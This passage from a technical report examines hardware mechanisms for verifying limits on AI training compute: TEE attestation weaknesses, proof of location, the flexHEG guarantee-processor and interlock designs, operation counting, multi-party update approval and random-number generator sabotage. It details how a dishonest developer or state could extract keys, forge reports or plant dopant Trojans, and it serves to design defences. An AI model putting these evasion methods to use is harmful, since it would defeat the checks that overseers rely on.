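The vendors do not dispute that the memory attacks work. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. Intel (2025) explained in response to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. AMD took the same position on Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and on TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and planned no mitigations for either.

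Excluding physical access from the security guarantees is defensible for the cloud customers these products were built for. An intruder at a Google data centre would have to get past armed guards and biometric checks, install the interposer on a running system and get out again. According to the Ritual essay, this would be hard to do without leaving traces or prompting someone inside to talk. Asad and colleagues likewise see the recent attacks as confirming that vendors were right to exclude physical access.

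A prover who owns the building already has physical access to the servers. At 15 minutes a server, one team with one interposer could extract a key from each of the 1,250 servers in the running example in about 313 hours, or 13 days of continuous work, plus the time to open and close the machines. KU Leuven warns that anyone with access to the motherboard can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. The prover's main risk would be that a technician reports the extraction.

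AMD sometimes fixes problems it never promised to prevent. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists December 2025 updates against a different physical attack, which could let an attacker run code on the security processor. The company called them an extra layer of defence. The memory attacks are harder to fix because the encryption is built into the processor, and Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change it. The integrity mode Intel recommends can help against interference like that used in Battering RAM, but detecting altered data does not stop a device that only reads memory traffic. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

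### Revocation and limits on each device

Even if nobody can repair the chip, the manufacturer can revoke the stolen key so that verifiers reject anything signed with it. But somebody first has to discover the theft and report it. A prover who had extracted the key from its own chip would not report it, and the signatures would look the same as before.

Sakurai notes that even when someone reports a theft, the vendor may take time to update its records. The owner of an Intel machine can also reset it to give it a new identity, which invalidates endorsements of the old one. This is useful after a break-in or when buying a used server, but a dishonest owner could just extract the new key.

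Revocation also requires trust in the manufacturer, which could invalidate the evidence from honest machines or decline to revoke a compromised machine's key. A state might object to a foreign company having that power over its proof of compliance.

Another approach is to limit how much each device can attest to. The verifier could reject a report of more than eight GPUs from an eight-GPU server, or of more than 24 hours of work by one device in a day. This would stop a prover from using one stolen key to claim a thousand protected machines that don't exist, provided the verifier has an accurate list of chips and the manufacturer gave each chip only one identity.

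It would do much less to expose hidden work. To conceal a training run, a prover needs each forged report to show an ordinary server doing a normal day of permitted work. If the prover has a key from every server, it can send the right number of reports even if all of them are false.

### Proof of location and ownership

The verifier could also ask where the machine is and who controls it, which ordinary attestation doesn't show. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and the Ritual essay points out that anyone could run it on an Intel server at home. The resulting TDX attestation would look just like one from a Google data centre.

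*Proof of Cloud* proposes a way to check that a trusted execution environment (TEE) is running in a cloud provider's data centre. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records what software the machine started and signs the record. In the proposal, the cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its own data centres. The verifier then checks that the overlapping parts of the TPM's record and the TEE's report match. This check is meant to catch a prover who combines a TEE report from a machine at home with a TPM record from the cloud.

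The researchers built a prototype on Intel TDX machines rented from Google. AMD's SEV-SNP currently lacks the running measurements that the comparison needs. Sakurai objects that TPMs have their own vulnerabilities, some of which an attacker can exploit without physical access, and that reading a TPM takes 300 to 550 milliseconds.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate effort supported by several blockchain projects, keeps a registry of chips and their locations. Only the lowest of its three planned levels of assurance was operating when the Ritual essay appeared. At that level, human witnesses confirm that a provider controls a particular chip. According to the essay, this is unlikely to scale to open networks. The method would be more practical for a declared data centre, where inspectors checking 50 servers a day would finish all 1,250 in 25 days. They would know where each chip was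 on the day of the visit, but would have to trust the witnesses and whoever maintains the registry.

TEE Anchor, Sakurai's own proposal, is simpler. An organisation reads each processor's unique identifier from evidence signed by the vendor, then issues its own certificate for that identifier. The verifier runs the usual attestation checks and confirms that the two identifiers match. In Sakurai's tests on Intel machines, this added about 5 milliseconds. A key stolen from a machine elsewhere fails the identifier check, because the vendor's certificate ties it to an identifier the organisation never endorsed. If a machine is sold or compromised, the organisation can revoke its certificate without waiting for the vendor.

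Intel offers a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsements, but only for its own processors. AMD can supply cloud providers with attestation keys that identify the provider, but apparently does not supply them to other kinds of organisations.

According to the Ritual essay, every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could join or started doing so. None said it would remain open to anyone with a valid attestation.

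Both *Proof of Cloud* and TEE Anchor assume that whoever has physical control of the machine will protect it. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with access to the endorsing organisation's hardware. In compliance checking, that organisation may well be the prover, which has a reason to attack the chip. Its endorsement would then confirm only that the prover has the chip.

The idea works better when a developer rents its chips from a cloud company that has no stake in the result. *Proof of Cloud* expects such a company to value its reputation more than anything it could gain by cheating. That is plausible when the customer is small, but less so when the cloud company trains large models itself or its government wants the cheating to succeed.

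The verifier could issue the endorsements instead, after recording each chip during an inspection. A forged report would then have to be signed with a declared chip's key, so keys taken from machines bought elsewhere would not work. The verifier would still need seals or protective enclosures to know whether anyone had opened the server since the inspection.

### When the signature algorithm fails

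If there were a practical way to calculate a private key from its public key, a thief could get the key without the chip, however well the hardware was protected. The public keys are in the certificates, including the manufacturer's root certificate. A forger could calculate the manufacturer's private root key and use it to certify any number of imaginary devices.

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on weaknesses in current cryptography. It doesn't name any algorithms, so a verifier cannot tell from it whether the signatures used in attestation are affected.

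Quantum computers could in principle break the elliptic-curve signatures that chips use today. In 2024, the US standards agency NIST published ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature algorithm designed to resist such attacks. The attestation designs examined here have not yet adopted it. NVIDIA's 2025 specification uses the elliptic curve P-384, and so does AMD's SEV-SNP as Asad and colleagues described it in June 2026.

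Switching from P-384 to ML-DSA would make attestations larger. A signature takes 96 bytes with P-384 and 4,627 bytes with the strongest version of ML-DSA. For a chain of five certificates like the one on NVIDIA's GPUs, the keys and signatures would grow from about 1 KB to about 36 KB. A verifier could handle that easily, but it may be awkward for the small processors that produce attestations and for message formats with fixed sizes. During the changeover, chips could sign each report with both algorithms and verifiers could require both signatures, so a forger would have to break both.

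A firmware update might be enough to add the new signatures, but it wouldn't make them trustworthy, because the boot code can't be changed after manufacture and would still check firmware with the old algorithm. If that algorithm had been broken, a prover could forge approval for its own firmware and use it to access the new signing key. The verifier would need chips whose boot code already checked firmware with a post-quantum algorithm.

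Old records would also become unreliable, because a prover who can forge signatures can backdate a report. The verifier could trust only the copies it had stored before forgery became possible.

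## Guarantee processors

The attacks on Intel and AMD chips worked because the verifier's evidence came from processors whose makers never promised to protect them against their owners. In the flexHEG proposal, Petrie and colleagues would instead get the evidence from a guarantee processor, a second, much simpler chip placed next to the accelerator to monitor its work.

A TEE is built into the processor that does the work, so the verifier has to trust a complicated chip's reports about itself, even though the chip's design is largely secret. A guarantee processor would do none of the AI work, so it could be small. Petrie and Aarne argue that outsiders could audit it much more easily than a whole accelerator, and that its designers could publish how it works without giving away trade secrets. In the strongest versions, the verifier would not have to trust the accelerator at all. An operator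 can run a job outside a TEE and leave no record, but a guarantee processor would monitor every job on its accelerator.

A guarantee processor could be far slower than the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it enough computing power to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, about half a percent of the total, so that it could spot-check results. It would also need a reliable clock, a random number generator and storage for months of logs. Ideally, its signatures would resist attacks by quantum computers from the start.

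A guarantee processor would still sign its reports with a private key, and the prover could try to steal that key or cut the chip out of the circuit, so flexHEG also includes a secure enclosure around both chips.

### From a memo to three reports

David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), developed the original idea. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo from August 2024, set two requirements. First, nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by expert tampering, without permanently disabling the chip. Second, whoever sets the rules should be able to change them without replacing the hardware.

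The memo described four layers. A secure processor would decide whether a job was allowed. It would receive information such as the accelerator's instructions, its performance counters and the time. Sensors would detect tampering and trigger a mechanism to destroy the chip, and a battery or similar source would keep everything running when the chip was unplugged. According to the memo, the design would not need chip registries or human inspections because each chip would check itself. The stated hope was to have convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

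Later that month, *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) detailed a design with a separate secure processor on every accelerator. It also reported that work had begun on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts, at a cost of less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI chip. The prototype was not meant to meet all the security requirements.

In the February talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) divided control of the chip between its owner and the authority that governs it. The owner should be able to trust that the chip will never leak or alter the owner's data, whatever updates it receives later. The authority should be able to trust that the chip will not run forbidden computations, whatever the owner does to it.

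ARIA then commissioned three reports, all dated April 2025. The first is an overview, the second covers the engineering, and *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses uses in international security.

The overview gives up part of the original plan. Petrie and colleagues concluded that many safety properties of AI models are too vague for a chip to check by itself. They also doubted that anyone could justifiably trust a new device to be flawless before it had been widely used. Early versions would therefore need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a list of who owns each chip and where it is. The memo's plan was meant to avoid both. The reports also made enforcement optional, so that a flexHEG device could only produce evidence.

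By April 2025 there was a prototype that monitored an accelerator from outside by measuring its power use at high resolution. Such a device is easy to attach, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that power use alone is weak evidence. Petrie and Aarne also mention the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, which were building signed training records on existing TEEs, and see such software as a good place to develop automated checks that could later move to dedicated hardware.

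### Where to put it

A guarantee processor's location determines what it can read and how a prover might deceive or remove it. The table compares four locations.

| Place | What it could read | How a prover might get around it | Fitting it to existing machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator die | Instructions, memory and internal state | Very difficult, since the signals stay inside the chip | Only by reprogramming processors already on the die, with the manufacturer's help |
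| Beneath the memory stacks | Traffic between the accelerator and its memory | Difficult, since the attacker has to get inside the chip package | Not possible |
| In the network controller | Data sent between servers; accelerator memory on request | Use a connection that bypasses the controller, or falsify the memory readings | Possible by replacing the controller |
| On the server management module | Power use and other board data; perhaps accelerator memory on request | Falsify the readings | Easiest, since the module plugs in |

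NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors on each GPU. Some of them run the GPU System Processor, which can access everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. New firmware could perhaps turn one of these into a guarantee processor, but the GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Outsiders would also struggle to confirm what the firmware does because the chip's design is secret. A new block on the die with a published design would be easier to audit, but it would require a new generation of chips.

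If the guarantee processor is a separate part rather than part of the accelerator's die, someone could also divert accelerators from the supply chain before the factory adds it. The interim report suggests pairing the two chips cryptographically, so that the accelerator cannot operate without its own guarantee processor.

**Memory.** AI accelerators keep model weights and intermediate results in stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to the main die. In *Guaranteeable Memory*, Petrie proposes an open-source chip beneath these stacks. It would read the memory traffic directly, take snapshots of memory and recompute random samples of the claimed work. The verifier would not need to trust the main die, and one design could suit several companies' accelerators because they use the same memory standard.

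Memory makers may find this easier as the technology changes. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, expect the HBM4 generation to bring custom base dies, the bottom layer of the stack, and discuss plans for custom memory at OpenAI, NVIDIA and AMD. However, those companies want better performance and would need a separate reason to give up space to a monitor. The monitor would also miss any data that stays in the accelerator's own caches.

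The **network controller** connects an accelerator to other servers. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 handles 800 gigabits a second and already contains programmable processors and encryption circuits. Data centre operators can replace it with another company's product, as Amazon does in its racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs. Petrie and Aarne consider the network controller the most promising component for outside developers to modify.

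However, the network controller can't monitor the NVLink traffic among the 72 GPUs in one of those racks, because that traffic never passes through it. A verifier who relied on the controller would have to treat the rack as a single unit and ensure that every other way in or out was sealed.

The controller could partly make up for this by reading the accelerator's memory directly, but the readings pass through several other components, where a skilled attacker might falsify them. NVIDIA's confidential mode also blocks such direct access, so a prover could not use both protections at once unless NVIDIA changed the mode.

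A server's management module is a small computer for remote administration, and a recent standard puts it on a replaceable card. The AI work hardly depends on this card, so a data centre could swap it with little disruption. For the same reason, the card cannot monitor the work directly and relies on readings from other components.

A verifier could also combine several of these sources. A prover who falsified the memory readings would then have to produce matching network traffic and power use.

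### The interlock

Individually, the accelerators in a large training run look much like those in a small one, since they all multiply matrices. The data they exchange reveals the size of the job. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an interlock, a component on the only path for data and instructions into and out of the accelerator.

The simplest interlock holds passing data in a buffer that the guarantee processor can read. A more capable version also encrypts data leaving the enclosure. Either version could enforce a rule by withholding data from a job that breaks it, which would not damage the chip.

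Engineers can build an interlock without knowing how the accelerator works inside, which helps with proprietary chips and makes the interlock easier to adapt to new ones. But it has to keep up with the traffic, which is heavier closer to the die. An H100 exchanges about 3 TB a second with its memory, 900 GB over NVLink and 128 GB over PCIe, the connection that leads to the wider network. Unlike a device that only takes measurements, an interlock would delay every job if it were slow, and data centres might have to replace it whenever accelerators got faster.

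### Encrypted cluster formation

An interlock also has to know where incoming data came from. Petrie and Aarne describe a procedure for setting up a cluster in which the guarantee processors control all the encryption keys:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others, with a unique identifier for each device.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the declaration and lists the devices to which it will send data.
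3. It looks up their public keys in a table stored on the device. Alternatively, it requests the keys from an outside authority, which can approve or reject the connections.
4. It generates a random session key for its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and use it to read data from that sender.

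An accelerator that is not on the list has no session keys and cannot read the data, so the prover cannot secretly add it to the run. If an outside authority supplies the public keys, it also learns the layout of every cluster before work begins. A treaty body might want this information, but a developer could reasonably object to revealing it.

Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients because AI jobs often send the same data to many devices. A cluster of 10,000 devices then needs 10,000 session keys, instead of the almost 50 million it would need with one for each pair of devices. However, an attacker who breaks into one device gets the session key of every device that sends data to it, and can use those keys to read or forge messages from those devices. To limit forgery, each sender could occasionally use its private key to sign a hash of what it has sent.

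Some network switches add up numbers from different accelerators as the data passes through. These switches would need their own guarantee processors to decrypt the numbers.

The proposed cipher, AES-GCM, encrypts data and adds a tag that exposes any alteration. Petrie and Aarne estimate what this would cost on an H100. The encryption has 14 rounds of roughly four operations on each byte, which they round to 50 operations. The tag takes about half as many again, for a total of 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit integers, so

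share of computing power = bytes a second × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15)

| Traffic | Bandwidth | Operations a second | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 6.75 × 10^13 | about 3% |
| Memory | 3 TB/s | 2.25 × 10^14 | about 11% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10^12 | about 0.5% |

Their printed formula for PCIe contains the memory bandwidth by mistake, but the 0.5% they give is correct for 128 GB a second.

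These are order-of-magnitude figures, and specialised circuits could do the work more efficiently. Asad and Grunseid's tests on Blackwell showed that encryption also takes up bandwidth. Petrie and Aarne suggest, as a rough guide, that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in normal circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level political support.

If full encryption is too expensive, devices could authenticate a secret random sample of the blocks they send. Suppose the sender puts a real tag on one block in 100, with fake tags on the rest, and the recipient checks half of the real ones. An attacker who alters one block has a 99.5% chance of escaping detection. For 1,000 altered blocks, the chance is

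0.995^1000 ≈ 0.7%

This would catch large-scale tampering but would often miss a single false number. Devices would therefore have to authenticate the most important messages, including the operation counts, every time. The data would also no longer be confidential.

### Counting operations across a cluster

Authenticated messages let the devices count the operations used to produce a model. Petrie and Aarne describe two lies that ordinary accounting might miss. A developer could claim to use 80% of a data centre for answering users and 20% for training, when all of it is training one model. Or the developer could present the stages of one long run as a series of unrelated projects.

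In their scheme, each interlock keeps a log with a separate count for every device that could have influenced its data:

1. The operator switches the accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then switches it on again.
2. The interlock creates a new session identifier and sets its own count to zero. The count rises as the accelerator works.
3. Whenever the interlock sends data to another device, it sends its entire log first.
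4. The receiving interlock adds any sources missing from its own log. If a source appears in both logs, it keeps the higher count.

In symbols, when device B receives data from device A, B updates its count for each source *s*:

L_B(s) = max(L_B(s), L_A(s))

The total behind B's data is the sum of all the counts in L_B. A device's count only goes up, so its highest count is also its most recent.

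A single running total would be simpler, but it would count some work twice. Suppose A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B. B performs another 1,000 and sends its result back to A.

| Step | Separate counts | Single total |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A's log: A 2,000 | A has 2,000 |
| B receives the result and performs 1,000 | B's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 | B has 3,000 |
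| A receives B's result | A's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 | A adds 3,000 to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000 |

The correct total is 3,000. A single total does not show that 2,000 of the operations B reports were A's. Accelerators in a training run exchange results constantly, so the error would soon become very large.

The log is small. Each entry needs one bit to show whether the source is a device or outside data, 16 bytes for the identifier and 12 bytes for the count. That comes to about 280 KB for the 10,000 accelerators in the running example and roughly 30 MB for a million sources. Petrie and Aarne consider 30 MB insignificant next to the gigabytes that accelerators usually exchange, though it would add substantial overhead to short messages. In a very large cluster, some devices could summarise the counts for a group.

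If the accelerator keeps working while it sends a long message, the log at the front of the message will be out of date before the message ends. The sender can add an allowance for this extra work and stop sending if the work exceeds the allowance. The resulting error does not build up, because the receiver keeps the highest count for each source and never adds two counts for the same source.

The total covers all the work that could have influenced a result, so it may overstate what went into a model. If a job receives even one message from an unrelated job, it takes on that job's count. The total can also miss discarded work, such as failed attempts at writing synthetic training examples, if no message carries the results onward.

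### Results that come back as outside data

Switching the accelerators off resets their counts, so a prover could train a model to just under the limit, save the weights, restart the machines and load the weights as ordinary input. A signed log exported with the weights can let a later job count the earlier work, but a dishonest prover would leave out the log.

The interlock would therefore record the hash and size of all data that enters from outside. Petrie and Aarne offer two ways to handle these entries. An auditor could inspect the data, perhaps by sampling it and checking the sources, and then sign the same hash to confirm that people produced the data. Or the rules could require outside data to be old. An auditor who received the hash months earlier could confirm the data's age, or the prover could show it by having published the hash on a public blockchain. The system could accept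 small amounts of unexplained data as long as it kept a running total.

In their example, each run has a limit of 10^26 operations and outside data must be three months old. They calculate that reaching 10^27 would take a prover ten restarts and at least 30 months. But ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so 27 months is closer.

The delay has a proportionally greater effect on a larger fleet. The 10,000 accelerators in the running example need 289 days for each run of 10^26, or almost eight years for ten runs, so a 27-month delay lengthens the project by less than a third. With 100,000 accelerators, all ten runs take 289 days, so the same delay almost quadruples the total time.

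A prover could also split a training run between clusters that it claims are separate and pass data between them. A much shorter delay might be enough to prevent this, because accelerators training one model have to exchange updates so often that holding incoming data for a few seconds could slow them considerably. The interlock could hold the data itself if it had a large enough buffer.

### Where the local count comes from

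The scheme reliably combines counts from different devices, but it assumes that each interlock has an accurate count of its own accelerator's operations. Petrie and Aarne suggest obtaining this count by reading the accelerator's performance counters, examining the programs it runs or estimating from its power use. Performance counters are the most direct source, but they are part of the accelerator, so a verifier who uses them is trusting the chip that the guarantee processor was supposed to check.

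According to the interim report, the guarantee processor can rely on its own clock cycles and the data that passes through it even if the accelerator is untrustworthy. The verifier could therefore assume that the accelerator worked at full speed whenever it was on. This assumption is hard to cheat but very pessimistic. The fleet in the running example uses 40% of its capacity, so it would appear to reach 10^26 operations after 116 days, having performed only 4 × 10^25. An honest developer would have to accept a limit 60% lower in practice or provide better evidence.

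Better evidence could come from a compute graph, a record of every operation and the data that went into it. The developer's software would declare each operation as it happened. The guarantee processor would recompute a random part of the result, while the interlock confirmed the transfers between devices. Recomputing samples shows that the declared work took place, but it doesn't rule out undeclared work when the accelerator would otherwise be idle. The verifier would have to limit that work by other means, such as timing or power.

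The records would also become large. Petrie and Aarne assume that each accelerator performs ten operations a second and that each operation takes 1 KB to describe. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would then produce 1 GB of records a second, and a million would produce 10 GB, too much for one device to store. The devices would have to divide the records among themselves and summarise them as they went along. Petrie and Aarne think this kind of logging would be the most significant advance because it could support many rules besides a limit on operations, but they expect it to need substantial research.

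### How several parties approve a rule

A flexible system needs a way to change its rules, and whoever controls that process controls the chips. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor accept an update only if *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. The device hashes the new firmware and checks each signature against its list of public keys. It installs the update once *k* different parties on the list have provided valid signatures.

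Suppose five states hold keys and any three can approve an update. Two states acting together cannot impose a rule, but three can block one. In general, it takes

n − k + 1

parties to block an update. If all five have to sign, each state has a veto, which it could also use against an urgent security fix. The rules could set different thresholds for different changes, such as a low one for adjusting a number within an agreed range and a high one for replacing the whole system. An update could even change the list of parties or the number of signatures required.

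If the devices only provide evidence, updates can be voluntary. Each attestation records which rules the device was using, and the verifier can reject old ones. If the devices also enforce the rules, updating is more difficult because a prover could refuse to install a stricter rule. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the accelerator should periodically need a new licence, which would specify the oldest firmware allowed. With three-month licences, a prover could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Dalrymple wants updates to be possible about every ten minutes, so that authorities could respond to an AI emergency. The updates could travel through a one-way connection that lets no data out.

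If licences expire and renewing them also takes three signatures out of five, any three states can stop every accelerator by withholding their signatures. One remedy is to let devices always fall back on a basic set of rules, such as a maximum cluster size. Nobody could revoke these rules, so repairing a security flaw in them would require the users' cooperation.

### Misuse and false alarms

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge in their overview that a worldwide system for controlling computing power would have significant potential for abuse. They think the most important safeguard is to require several major states to approve every rule. They say that a system limited to verification gives governments no new power to compel anyone. This is mostly right for agreements between states, although a government could still order companies within its borders to hand over the evidence.

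The original plan included a stronger protection, a permanent ban on certain kinds of update. Dalrymple still listed this as a requirement in February 2025, but two months later he and his co-authors wrote in the overview that it was probably infeasible for early versions. Programmers would have to define ideas such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to recognise them, and then write flawless firmware that nobody could update.

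Secret updates are another concern because a signature proves that a party approved an update, but proving that a party did not sign one is much harder. Petrie and Aarne think this would probably require evidence from every device that holds a copy of the party's key. A state might also hide a flaw in the system that lets it disable a rival's accelerators or introduce subtle errors into their computations.

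Honest developers would face false alarms. A rule about total clock cycles is easy to check, but a rule against reinforcement learning, for example, might require software that classifies jobs by their patterns of activity. When the software misclassifies a job, the developer may not want to reveal the real job to correct the error. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could construct a harmless job that triggers the same error. The check could also miss forbidden work, especially if a prover can keep adjusting a job until it passes. The verifier could later run improved software on the old logs, so a prover worried about being caught that way would have to be more careful.

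Even rare mistakes would matter if the guarantee processor could stop a job. If it wrongly halted each accelerator once every ten years, a fleet of 10,000 would have 2.7 mistaken halts a day. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. At that rate, 10,000 accelerators would have about 5.4 interruptions a day, so the mistaken halts would add 50%. If the guarantee processor only reported suspected violations, its mistakes would take up inspectors' time but would not stop the training.

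Such checks cannot verify compliance with some rules. For example, an AI model searching for security flaws performs the same computation whether its user plans to repair them or exploit them.

### Replacing the chips already in use

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. Their estimates make this unlikely for guarantee processors integrated into new accelerators. They allow one to four years to add the hardware to all the leading designs. Using figures from the research group Epoch AI, they then allow 2.7 to 3.9 years after launch for the previous generation to stop being useful for frontier AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, the older chips would stop being useful for frontier AI between the summer of 2030 and the autumn of 2034. They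 would stay useful for longer if the growth in computing power slowed.

Retrofitted components or new firmware could be ready sooner, in two to four years, if they proved easy to integrate. Work that started in December 2026 would still miss the 2027 target by at least a year. The work would also require help from companies that have reasons to refuse. Accelerator makers have to sign the firmware, and large cloud companies already have their own network controllers and encryption systems, which would be expensive to replace.

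The research is fairly modest by industry standards. The estimates for the processor, the enclosure, the compute graph and the automated checks add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, and Petrie and Aarne describe a programme costing $10 million to $100 million. Most of the delay comes from integrating the system with commercial hardware and waiting for older accelerators to go out of use. Until then, the verifier would have to find and account for those unmonitored chips in some other way.

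## Secure randomness

A guarantee processor needs random numbers that the prover can't guess, both to generate session keys for each cluster and to choose which results to recompute. Petrie and Aarne also suggest storing hashes of an accelerator's memory at random moments, so that an auditor can later ask the developer to explain how one snapshot led to the next. A prover who knew the moments in advance could make sure that the memory held only permitted work each time.

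Verification needs random values for three purposes, with different requirements:

- **Secret keys** have to stay unpredictable to everyone except their owner.
- **Nonces** have to be different every time. For encryption that is enough, so a simple counter will do. The nonces that a verifier sends to check that a report is fresh must also be unpredictable, but the verifier generates those on its own equipment.
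- **Audit draws** decide which records the verifier checks. They can become public afterwards, but the prover must not foresee or influence them before it has committed to its records.

### Nonces that repeat

AES-GCM, the cipher proposed for traffic between guarantee processors, uses a key and a nonce to produce a stream of bits. It combines this keystream with the data by XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If a device encrypts two messages, P₁ and P₂, with the same key and nonce, both get the same keystream S. Anyone who intercepts the ciphertexts C₁ and C₂ can cancel it out:

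C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

An eavesdropper who knows one message can then read the other. The damage to authentication matters even more for compliance. Petrie and Aarne warn that a single repeat could let an attacker infer the secret key. More precisely, the attacker can learn the key used to compute the authentication tags, but not the AES key. That is enough to forge messages, so a prover could lower the operation counts that the guarantee processors send.

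Random nonces repeat sooner than one might expect, because each new nonce can match any of the earlier ones. With N possible values, the chance of a repeat reaches one half after about

1.18 × √N

uses. Suppose an interlock encrypts 900 GB of NVLink traffic a second in messages of 1 MB, so that it needs 900,000 nonces a second:

| Length of the random nonce | Uses before an even chance of a repeat | Time at 900,000 a second |
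|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | about 77,000 | less than a tenth of a second |
| 64 bits | about 5 billion | about 94 minutes |
| 96 bits | about 3.3 × 10^14 | about 12 years |

AES-GCM normally uses a 96-bit nonce, and repeating one under the same key can let an attacker forge messages. If a device chooses nonces at random and sends messages fast enough to have an even chance of a repeat within twelve years, the risk passes one in a million after about five days. An even chance is too high to accept. The device could replace its key more often, or it could number its messages and use the numbers as nonces. Numbering works in the proposed clusters because only one sender encrypts with each session key. The sender must never reuse a number under the same key, so after a power cut it should generate a new key before it sends anything.

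### From noise to bits

Keys must be unpredictable, so a chip makes them from physical noise, such as small variations in the timing of an oscillator, rather than from a counter. NIST's *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* describes the usual design, in which a circuit samples the noise and turns each sample into bits. An optional conditioning step then reduces bias in these raw bits, for example when ones are more common than zeros. The result seeds an algorithm that produces as many random-looking bits as the device needs.

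Engineers measure the unpredictability of the noise as min-entropy, which depends on how often the best possible guess is right:

H = −log₂(p_max)

Here p_max is the probability of the most likely value. A fair coin toss has one bit of min-entropy, while a bit that comes up 1 three times out of four has only 0.42 bits. NIST defines entropy relative to what an observer knows beforehand, so the same output can be unpredictable to a verifier but easy for the generator's designer to guess.

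### What health tests catch

Noise sources are fragile. In *Health tests in 90B*, NIST cryptographer Kelsey gives the example of oscillators that lock together and stop varying independently. The fault goes unnoticed because encryption still works and messages still arrive. Conditioning also hides it, since the conditioned output looks random even when the input is poor. NIST therefore requires tests on the raw samples, before conditioning.

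The repetition count test raises an alarm when the same value appears C times in a row:

C = 1 + ⌈−log₂(α) / H⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the acceptable rate of false alarms. For two bits of min-entropy per sample and a false alarm rate of 2^−20, about one in a million, C is 11. The adaptive proportion test detects a value that has become too common. For a source that is expected to provide one full bit per sample, the test raises an alarm when the first value in a window of 1,024 samples appears at least 589 times. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, runs both tests and two others, according to its *Theory of Operation*.

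These tests catch a dead source quickly but can be slow to catch a weak one. In NIST's example, a source that should provide eight bits per sample drops to four. With a strict limit on false alarms, the repetition test would need about a million samples to detect the drop. Kelsey explains that the limit must be strict because the tests never stop running. A false alarm rate of one in 100,000 would constantly interrupt a source that produces millions of bits. Laboratory testing doesn't make up for this weakness, since a laboratory examines a handful of devices at best and a successful product may have millions of units.

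A fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors was not caught by these safeguards. AMD (2025) confirmed in October that RDSEED, the instruction software uses to request a random seed, could return zero too often while signalling success. The fault affected the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction but not the 64-bit form. Affected products included the EPYC 9005 server processors. The fault was first reported on the Linux kernel mailing list, not through AMD's process for reporting vulnerabilities.

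AMD released corrected microcode for the EPYC 9005 that month. Until they installed it, users could switch to the 64-bit form of the instruction, hide the instruction from software, or treat every zero as a failure and try again. Retrying adds almost no overhead, because a working generator returns a 32-bit zero only once in about 4.3 billion requests. AMD describes the fault as a potential "misclassification of failure as success", which suggests that the processor may have signaled success when it had no good seed to return. Updating the processor does not repair keys that software had already made from bad seeds, so a cautious verifier would want those keys replaced.

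### Random to everyone except the designer

NIST's testing assumes that the developer has made a "good-faith effort" to build a sound generator. A state that helps make the chips that will monitor it may deliberately weaken the generator.

Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* how a factory could sabotage a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors by changing only the dopants, the impurities that give regions of silicon their electrical properties. Swapping the type of dopant in a few places leaves a circuit stuck at 0 or 1, while the wiring above it looks as it should.

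In Intel's design, noise seeds two 128-bit registers, K and c. The generator encrypts c with K to get each random number,

r = AES_K(c)

and then updates both registers. The Trojan fixes all of K and all but *n* bits of c at values the attacker knows. Each number then depends on only *n* unknown bits, and an attacker who wants to guess it has to try at most 2^n possibilities. For n = 32, that is 4.3 billion instead of 3.4 × 10^38.

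The sabotaged design still passed NIST's suite of statistical tests with n = 32. AES turns inputs that differ in a few bits into outputs that look unrelated, so the numbers seem random to anyone who doesn't know the fixed values. Health tests on the noise source wouldn't detect the Trojan either, because it doesn't alter that source.

Intel's generator also tests itself at start-up by processing a known input and comparing a 32-bit checksum with the expected one. The longer journal version, *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (2014), explains that an attacker can simulate different fixed values until the checksum matches, which takes about two billion tries on average. The altered chip then passes its self-test, which still detects ordinary manufacturing defects.

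If a guarantee processor contained this generator, a prover who knew the fixed values could recover a 128-bit session key by trying 4.3 billion candidates. The prover would not have to open the enclosure, so seals would not reveal the attack.

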